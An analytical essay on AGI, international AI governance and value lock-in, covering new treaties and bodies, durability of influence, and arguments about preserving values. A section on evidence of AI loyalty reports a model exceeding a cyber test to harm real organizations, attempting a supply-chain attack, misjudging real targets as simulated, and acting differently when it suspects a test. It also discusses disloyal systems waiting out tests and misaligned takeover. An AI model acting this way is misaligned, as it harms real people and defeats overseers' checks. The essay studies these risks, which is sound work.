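China has been building its own institutions for AI governance. President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and an action plan followed in July 2025. The plan supports a central role for the UN, open-source AI, common standards and help for developing countries. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

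Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which few governments would oppose. Xi presented the organization as a response to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organization has not yet shown that it can write rules that anyone follows, but if it does, China will have a head start in shaping them.

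The UN has two new bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a place to discuss rules, and an independent scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He told the Security Council the next day that the framework meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) has a fuller account. Guterres has no power to make the United States or China accept such a framework.

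Many governments at the Barbados summit also wanted access to computing power. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of it. Countries without advanced AI may care more about access to it than about how its builders test it. A major power that offered them access could probably win much support for its preferred rules, and China's plans are clearly designed with this in mind.

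France organized a smaller group. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration stayed open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine governments, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

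The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive evaluation results, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but doesn't restrict the release of such models. It sets no common limits on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

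These weak commitments could still matter later. The Paris Call builds on promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 and on a network that grew out of the national AI safety institutes. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If governments eventually agree on binding rules, they will probably start with existing definitions and tests, whoever has the best AI by then.

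### Is the technical leader using its position?

The American government mostly isn't trying to write international rules for advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to create a global system to control superintelligence, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). China called for shared global governance at the same meeting (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). President Trump called that week for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi's.

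American companies have been more active. At the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and for a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for states to check one another's most advanced systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes both speeches. In the United States, Trump brought together top executives in September, and they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

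Arguably, the United States is already using its lead to get what it prefers, which is as few rules as possible. An international limit on the most advanced models would have little effect if the country where companies build most of them didn't join, so the United States can block an agreement just by staying out. But China could also block one without being in the lead, since American companies would be reluctant to accept limits that their Chinese competitors ignored.

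The United States does use its position in other ways, such as controls on chips and programmes to export American AI. It also led one successful effort to write international norms. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. Drexel thinks the declaration has strengthened American leadership on autonomous weapons, and that the United States could do the same for AI in biotechnology and in high-risk industries. He lists its advantages as its alliances, its diplomatic experience and the reputation of its AI, most of which it would have even if a Chinese company built AGI first.

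A different president could use the American lead to write rules, so current policy doesn't show that a lead is useless. But the United States has the best AI now and mostly declines to write rules, so people who want it to race so that it can write them have to explain why it would want to after winning. Winning might even make the government less interested in rules, because it would have less to fear from other countries' AI.

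### An "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, argue that no single country is likely to succeed in setting the rules for military AI. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they point out that AI development is spread across many companies and countries and has few choke points, citing DeepSeek's progress despite American chip controls. They think an agreement between the United States and China alone wouldn't be enough either, because others, including the EU, also have significant capabilities, and private companies matter as much as states.

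They also doubt that traditional arms control could work. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. To check how a country uses AI, they might need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. The same software can also guide either a delivery drone or an attack drone. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

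So they suggest the more modest goal of keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Governments have made military technology easier to distinguish before, often for other reasons. Long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the 1960s. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian space agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground, so each side could more easily tell them apart. Military AI could run on special chips or separate networks, or carry a digital watermark.

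An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require anyone who wanted advanced military AI from its members to follow them. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe write that it began to keep competition among exporters fair and only later tried to limit the spread of weapons. The group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

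Companies might join such a cartel for money. Many retailers buy only wood that the Forest Stewardship Council has certified, and certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond companies benefit from the customs checks that governments carry out under the Kimberley Process, an agreement to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. AI companies could have similar reasons, since governments are large customers and will probably regulate military AI anyway.

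The proposal calls for the cartel to audit military AI systems regularly, even though it also argues that states won't accept inspections that reveal military secrets. Checking for a watermark reveals less than reading the code, but a country that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark out of systems it never showed to inspectors. The proposal doesn't fully solve this problem, and it says the details need a more extensive study.

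The cartel is also possible only if any secret lead would be short and cheating wouldn't bring a large advantage. In particular, the first country to build AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions are more plausible if nuclear deterrence survives AGI. A country that raced for a decisive lead would be undermining the conditions under which its rivals would agree to any rules.

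Even a successful cartel would do little to spread political values. Democracies and dictatorships could both mark their military AI as military, just as both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivals can agree on rules like these because they don't have to agree on how to govern a country.

### Fragmented rules

The world may end up with several sets of rules. Scott thinks that governance is already fragmenting as the United States, China and the EU take separate approaches, and that companies increasingly have to certify their products under more than one system. Kenya and Rwanda also have laws to keep data under local control, and the African Union is developing its own standards.

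In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts a deeper split, which he calls "fragmented coexistence", between commercial AGI and AGI that states build for defence and intelligence. He expects some common standards for transparency and safety in commercial AGI, because engineers, regulators and companies deal with these systems directly and can solve specific problems together. He expects an arms race in state AGI, because military planners know little about a rival's secret systems and tend to imagine its intentions in abstract and hostile terms. Neither cooperation nor conflict would automatically spread from one area to the other.

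Max's main example is less reassuring than he suggests. He relies on a 2020 study which found that the EU and Russia kept trading energy and exchanging students for years after they fell out over Ukraine. But since Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, the EU has stopped buying most of the gas it used to get from Russia. Commercial cooperation can apparently survive a tense rivalry but not a major war nearby. Max also notes that governments can deliberately treat a commercial technology as a security threat, as the United States did with advanced chips in 2022. A race for AGI would give them more reasons to do so, which would leave less room for common rules.

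If Max is roughly right, the first country to build AGI would probably have some influence over commercial standards but little over how its rivals' armies and police use AI, which is where political values matter most.

### How far the precedents carry over

The main difference between AI and earlier technologies is how little time the leader may have. Each of these rules took at least three years to go from proposal to effect:

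| Rules | Proposed | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | March 1970 | 8.3 years |
| Basic internet protocols | May 1974 | January 1983 | 8.7 years |
| GDPR | January 2012 | May 2018 | 6.3 years |
| EU AI Act (first provisions later) | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3.3 years |

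The United States leads China in AI by months, and even Anthropic hopes to extend that lead to only one to two years. A leader that began to negotiate on the day it built AGI would probably lose its lead before the rules took effect. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union completed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, but they had already been discussing a test ban for about five years. AGI might also speed up the drafting, but parliaments would still have to vote, and rivals would still want time to check the draft for hidden disadvantages. A government can impose chip controls almost at once, but a later government can drop them just as quickly.

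A shared regime would also be harder for AI than for nuclear technology, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is rare and hard to make, while anyone can copy a model's parameters. Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about verification, though. Inspectors could count chips and check large data centres without reading any military code, which might be enough for an agreement limiting how powerful the largest models can be. The United States and China also have some of the same fears that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons or its own AI to escape control. The atomic precedent is therefore most relevant to agreements about safety, which would not require one side to have won the race.

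The internet precedent may understate how much AI's builders could influence other countries. Internet protocols carry any message, but an AI model writes the message itself, so shared standards for how models answer political questions would affect users much more directly. For the same reason, governments that accepted American internet protocols would be far less likely to accept American standards for political answers, and China already has its own standards.

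The European precedent supports racing the least of the three. Europe spread its rules by being a large market and having a law ready when others wanted one, and the United States and China are also large markets. But AGI could weaken this kind of influence, as Europe's second thoughts about its AI Act suggest. If only the first builder could offer cures for diseases or rapid economic growth, many governments might accept its conditions to get them. This is the best argument that being first would matter more for AI than it did for earlier technologies. The leader would still have to be willing to share these benefits, as the United States was with reactors after 1953, and to ask other countries to adopt its rules in return before a rival made a similar offer with fewer conditions.

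## How AGI could preserve a set of values

Laws, treaties and customs change because the people who uphold them die, lose power or change their minds. AGI could replace many of those people with software that does none of these things. A country's early advantage in AI could then matter long after its rivals caught up, and some researchers think the effects could last for millions of years.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that AGI could preserve a set of values. They define a feature of the world as locked in when the range of its plausible long-run outcomes has narrowed sharply. Human extinction would be one example, but they worry most about global value lock-in.

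The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is hard to say what an AI system "could" change if its makers built it not to want to. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's values forever from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still reconsider.

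They argue that lock-in would be possible, not that it is likely. If AI could do every task as well and as cheaply as any person, a rich enough institution could use it to faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of goals until something outside stopped it. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They also say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that AGI could store values without loss and that an institution with uncontested power could defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by stopping economic and technological progress. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and alien civilizations might interfere. Leaving aliens aside, they think stability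 for that long is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20 percent.

### Storing values without errors

An institution that wants to preserve its values has to record them in enough detail to settle cases its founders never imagined. Writing isn't very good for this. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about technologies invented since. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds instead. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders until it could judge new ones as they would, and the institution could consult it centuries later. If scientists learned to emulate human brains in software, the founders could also preserve their own minds.

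Hardware sometimes corrupts data, but keeping several copies makes lasting errors very rare. Suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and that the institution goes by the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupt:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

With five copies, at least three have to go wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that falls to about 0.001 percent. Even if the institution repaired its bad copies every year, a majority of the five would almost certainly go wrong in the same year at some point in a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of that happening even once in a million years would be about 0.04 percent.

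Modern error-correcting codes do the same job with much less storage. Computers can protect long calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result.

All this assumes the errors are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year that something, such as a faulty update, corrupts every copy in the same way. The majority of five would then be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as before, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from earthquakes, but someone able to send the same bad instruction to all of them could still corrupt them.

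Keeping perfect copies of a rule doesn't settle how to interpret it in new situations. A constitution might give every citizen one vote. If some citizens are later AI systems that can duplicate themselves a million times the night before an election, someone has to decide whether each duplicate gets a vote. A stored mind could decide, but its answer might depend on how someone described the new world to it. Five identical minds given the same misleading description would probably make the same mistake.

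### Replacing human officials

Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials who have their own desires. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI systems could eventually be much more reliable. Designers could give them fewer competing desires, test them in simulated crises and perhaps read their thoughts.

The alignment problem would also be easier for such an institution than for today's companies. It would need only human-level systems, and if it had no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods to make them safe. The systems' values would only have to be close enough to the institution's, because a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to judge every borderline case exactly as its makers would.

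Even a loyal system might change as it learned. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that learns can run correctly and still end up with different goals. A system told to protect citizens from harm, for example, might gradually come to understand "harm" differently. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several precautions:

- The institution could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested.
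- Systems that had to learn a lot over a long time could work under supervisors that had learned less, and so had had less chance to drift. An AI researcher, for instance, might need approval for each new design from a copy of itself that had spent much less time on the subject.
- For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, present the evidence to them in different orders and check whether they agreed.
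- If some argument kept dividing the copies, simpler AI systems could learn to recognize it and keep it away from the rest.

An institution that feared change enough could stop all research in philosophy, and even technology. It could then keep values that made no sense on reflection, because it would not let anyone reflect on them.

These precautions work best against random drift. If the original system had misunderstood its founders, every reset would restore the misunderstanding, and the fresh copies would all share it. So the institution would have to get the original right, which depends on testing.

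A tester at least as capable as the system it tests should notice any clue that would give the test away. But a disloyal system could in principle behave well until it saw something testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and then turn on the institution. Supervisors could step in whenever such an input appeared, or look inside the system for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution could develop AGI transparent enough for such inspection, and that the institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

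### Suppressing challengers

Natural disasters would be a fairly small problem. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilization, or about once in a million years. The main danger from large asteroids and volcanic eruptions is that their dust can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, which AI systems running on nuclear power wouldn't need.

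People are a bigger threat, so the institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for space to create one there. Labor strikes wouldn't hurt it much, since loyal AI would do all the essential work. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch every person on Earth.

Finnveden and colleagues think this would be far more surveillance than necessary, but that an AI-driven economy could afford it. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using that much computing power to watch each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. After a decade at the fastest rate, the bill would be about $2 trillion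 a year, but at the slowest it would still exceed world output in 2022. Constant surveillance of everyone would therefore require much cheaper chips, much faster growth or both, which AGI could well bring.

Their main doubt about this part of the argument concerns cybersecurity. A world run from one centre might be vulnerable to a single attack in a way that today's divided world isn't.

### Why earlier regimes did not last

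Past rulers also tried to make their values permanent, but failed. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether each of four reasons for those failures would still apply after AGI.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also undermine a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, but AGI by itself doesn't create a world government.

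When leaders die, new leaders with new ideas replace them. AI systems wouldn't age, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing too. The evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, but Stalin and Mao died in office and their successors dropped many of their policies.

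New technology has also favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes like these would end once there was nothing left to invent. They could end sooner if one group was so far ahead that no invention could help another overtake it.

Rebellion would be much harder if, as Aschenbrenner expects, robotic police never changed sides. An uprising without help from the security forces would have little chance against a sufficiently powerful regime.

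A country with loyal AGI could therefore largely solve the problems of succession and rebellion at home, but it couldn't stop foreign influence or foreign inventions while other countries remained independent.

### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument. He imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in many places and reloads the original to check later versions. He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

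MacAskill then describes other ways people might gain more control over the future, such as immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of one person may come into conflict, because each cares about its own happiness. A regime in which every copy of Stalin wanted to be in charge doesn't seem very stable. AI systems that cared only about Stalin's goals would serve him better.

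People might also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported him, and would not need the surveillance described above. The values of a democracy could become fixed in the same way. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If moral progress works like that, a generation that designed its children to agree with it could end moral progress without meaning to.

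People might also modify themselves so that their values can't change. A religious zealot could choose to be permanently certain of his faith, and a party loyalist could prove her devotion by making it irreversible. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to lock in whatever views were respectable at the time. Self-modification matters more when combined with immortality, because a ruler who lives for a thousand years might otherwise change his mind.

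Unlike Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill estimates how likely this is. He thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have lasting effects of this kind. He also expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He bases that figure on his own judgment rather than a model. Most of his mechanisms also assume that people will be able to decide precisely what a mind wants, which nobody can do at present.

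### Current evidence on loyal AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, says that "alignment is not solved". In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. They also found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

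One of the clearest failures happened during the institute's own tests in July 2026. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

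In one case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were only simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An AI police force with this weakness would guard a constitution poorly, because anyone planning a coup could try to convince it that the coup was an exercise.

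Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's alignment tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, and found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema, who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

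An AI system's suspicion that it is being tested may be useful. Finnveden and colleagues want tests so realistic that a system can't tell whether it is in one, and a system that always suspected a test would always have a reason to behave well. But it might learn to recognize real opportunities to misbehave, or care less about harm when it thinks nothing around it is real. Mythos 5's reasoning in July looks like an example of the second problem.

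If tests can't establish loyalty, the institution would have to look inside its systems. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into parts that people could understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text look more promising, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The need for them is growing, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

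Researchers also have to make sure that their explanations reflect what a network has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got results that suggested it was responding to their emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of the same problem in AI, since several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. An inspector using such methods could find signs of loyalty in a network that had learned nothing.

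Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that much of the field misread early evidence as showing that networks were too tangled to understand. In one well-known image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer, but ordinary design improvements made at least 99 percent of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, an inspector who understood each neuron would still have to work out whether billions of them together made the model loyal.

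Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. But permanently locking in values requires a much higher standard than releasing a product. If an institution replaced its AI systems a hundred times over the centuries, and each new generation had an independent 1 percent chance of hidden disloyalty, the chance that at least one generation was disloyal would be 63 percent. The institution could avoid most of this risk by never upgrading, but only if it had no rivals that did.

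*AGI and Lock-in* is about what a rich and patient institution could eventually do, so none of this refutes it. AGI could also speed up alignment research, since many copies of it could analyse a network piece by piece. But a country that built AGI in the next few years might have to rely on alignment methods not much better than today's. If those methods failed badly, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably take over. The future might then be locked in to values other than those of the country that won the race.

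### Reasons to expect values to keep changing

The economist Robin Hanson has long been sceptical about preserving values. In *On value drift* (2018), he writes that values have consistently moved away from those of earlier generations, much like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go. If so, the values of an AGI's builders would eventually disappear too.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't prove that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still ends up in one slot. History therefore doesn't rule out lock-in, though this argument doesn't show that lock-in is close. The stronger reply is that AGI could remove some causes of past change, such as the death of leaders.

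Hanson also argues that complex systems rot. Software, companies and empires accumulate changes that make them harder to adapt, until newer ones replace them. Keeping perfect copies of an institution's original AI wouldn't prevent this, because the rot is in how the institution's parts have come to depend on one another. The institution could restore an earlier version of everything, but it would lose whatever it had learned since. But rot is usually fatal only when a healthier competitor can take over. A world government with no competitors could decay for a very long time and still enforce its values.

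Space might produce such competitors. In 1998, Hanson described a future in which natural selection acts on differences among space colonists, so the values that spread furthest may not be the ones the colonists started with. Finnveden and colleagues answer that every expedition could carry the same stored values and an agreed procedure for settling differences. This would work if one institution sent all the expeditions, but not if rivals sent their own.

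Another objection is that no civilization has ever had much central control over its culture, so fashion, religion and competition would keep changing people's values even if AI did exactly what its makers wanted. But an institution that relied on loyal AI wouldn't need to control the beliefs of people who had no power over it. The objection is more convincing for a democracy, where voters keep the power to choose something new.

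Careful reasoning might also lead everyone to similar values in the end. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could then keep different values only by refusing to investigate some philosophical questions. If values do converge, it matters less who builds AGI first, provided that the winner lets people reason about their values.

Leaders could make an institution's goals permanent in steps, although perhaps almost nobody would choose to do so all at once. They could start with a few decades of stability, for the understandable reason that AGI might otherwise bring wars and upheavals faster than people could cope with, and then extend it later.

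### The assumption of a dominant institution

The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, that values could last for millions of years whatever anyone else did, applies only to an institution that has uncontested military and economic superiority, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and wants to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues don't argue that the first country to build AGI would be in this position. They imagine, for example, that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself.

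A country that had won the race while its rivals kept their nuclear weapons would be much weaker than a dominant institution. It couldn't put its rivals' citizens under surveillance or stop their governments from building their own AGI. It would also find it harder to keep its own AI loyal. A dominant institution can use inefficient but safe methods, refuse to upgrade and ban inventions that might cause trouble, but a country with capable rivals would fall behind if it did these things for long.

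MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a dominant power will emerge in the decades after AGI, because even a small lead could grow very quickly once AI improves itself. He also thinks that a country could lock in values within its own borders without dominating any other country. In his view, such a division of the world could be preserved by defence dominance, which means that holding territory or power is much easier than taking it. But if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the race could dominate other nuclear powers only with their agreement.

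## How long values would last when no power can defeat the others

Suppose that the United States builds AGI first and China keeps a working nuclear deterrent. Neither country is then the dominant institution that the strongest argument for lock-in requires, but some effects of the American lead could still last. They could last in four different places:

- the values in the AI models that people use
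- international rules
- a regime's control of its own population
- a set of values shared by every powerful country

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a dictatorship might survive for centuries after everyone stopped using the models that were popular when it began.

### Yearly risks and half-lives

One way to compare them is by the chance that each ends in any given year. If that chance is always p, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The half-life, the point at which something is as likely to have ended as not, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) years.

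| Chance of ending each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 years | almost zero |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |

Nobody knows the real rates, and the past may be a poor guide to them. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI systems could think much faster than people, so people might live through many wars and shifts of power in a single year. If AGI caused ten years' worth of upheaval each year, something with a 1 percent yearly risk of ending would have a risk of almost 10 percent, and its half-life would fall from 69 years to about 7. Once there was little left to invent, the yearly risk could drop well below 1 percent.

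### Models and the current lead

A model's values spread only while people use that model or a successor with the same values, so it matters how soon competitors catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until the next release, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

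Other measures give a larger gap. The research organization Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Companies have private models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

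AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead in AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but is uncertain about this. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

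Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI may have to make researchers roughly ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress, because they also need computing power to train models and test ideas. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. Cotra thinks this contribution could grow very quickly, since better AI would speed up researchers further. A developer trailing the leader would get the same help from its own AI some months later.

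The leader's more lasting advantage may be in chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. If the Chinese company initially needed four months to reach the leader's current level, then after a year at these speeds it would need almost 15 months to reach the leader's new level, assuming it copied nothing. But Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight by stealing a model or its algorithms, or by training on its outputs.

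Recent reporting is mixed on whether Chinese AI companies are catching up. Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* how they are narrowing the gap through efficiency. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave them up to nine months behind.

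Customers wouldn't all switch as soon as a rival caught up, so the values in a popular model would probably outlast its lead. A 10 to 30 percent risk of displacement each year seems a reasonable guess, which gives their influence a half-life of roughly two to seven years. That influence could end if a cheaper rival replaced the model, if adopters retrained it, or if the builder changed it because a new government or chief executive wanted different answers. A lead of 15 months would extend the influence by only about a year, unless the builder used the time to do something that outlasted the lead.

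### Rules and treaties enforced by AGI

International rules usually last longer than products. The American-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences was in force for 30 years, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles for 31, and New START for 15. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for almost 57 years. Three of these treaties ended over a combined total of about 133 years in force, a rate of 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, half of such treaties would end within about 30 years. Four famous treaties are too few for a precise estimate, but international rules probably last for decades rather than years or centuries.

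Such treaties tend to end when a party decides it would be better off without the limits, or that the other side is cheating. The United States left the first treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, and the second in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

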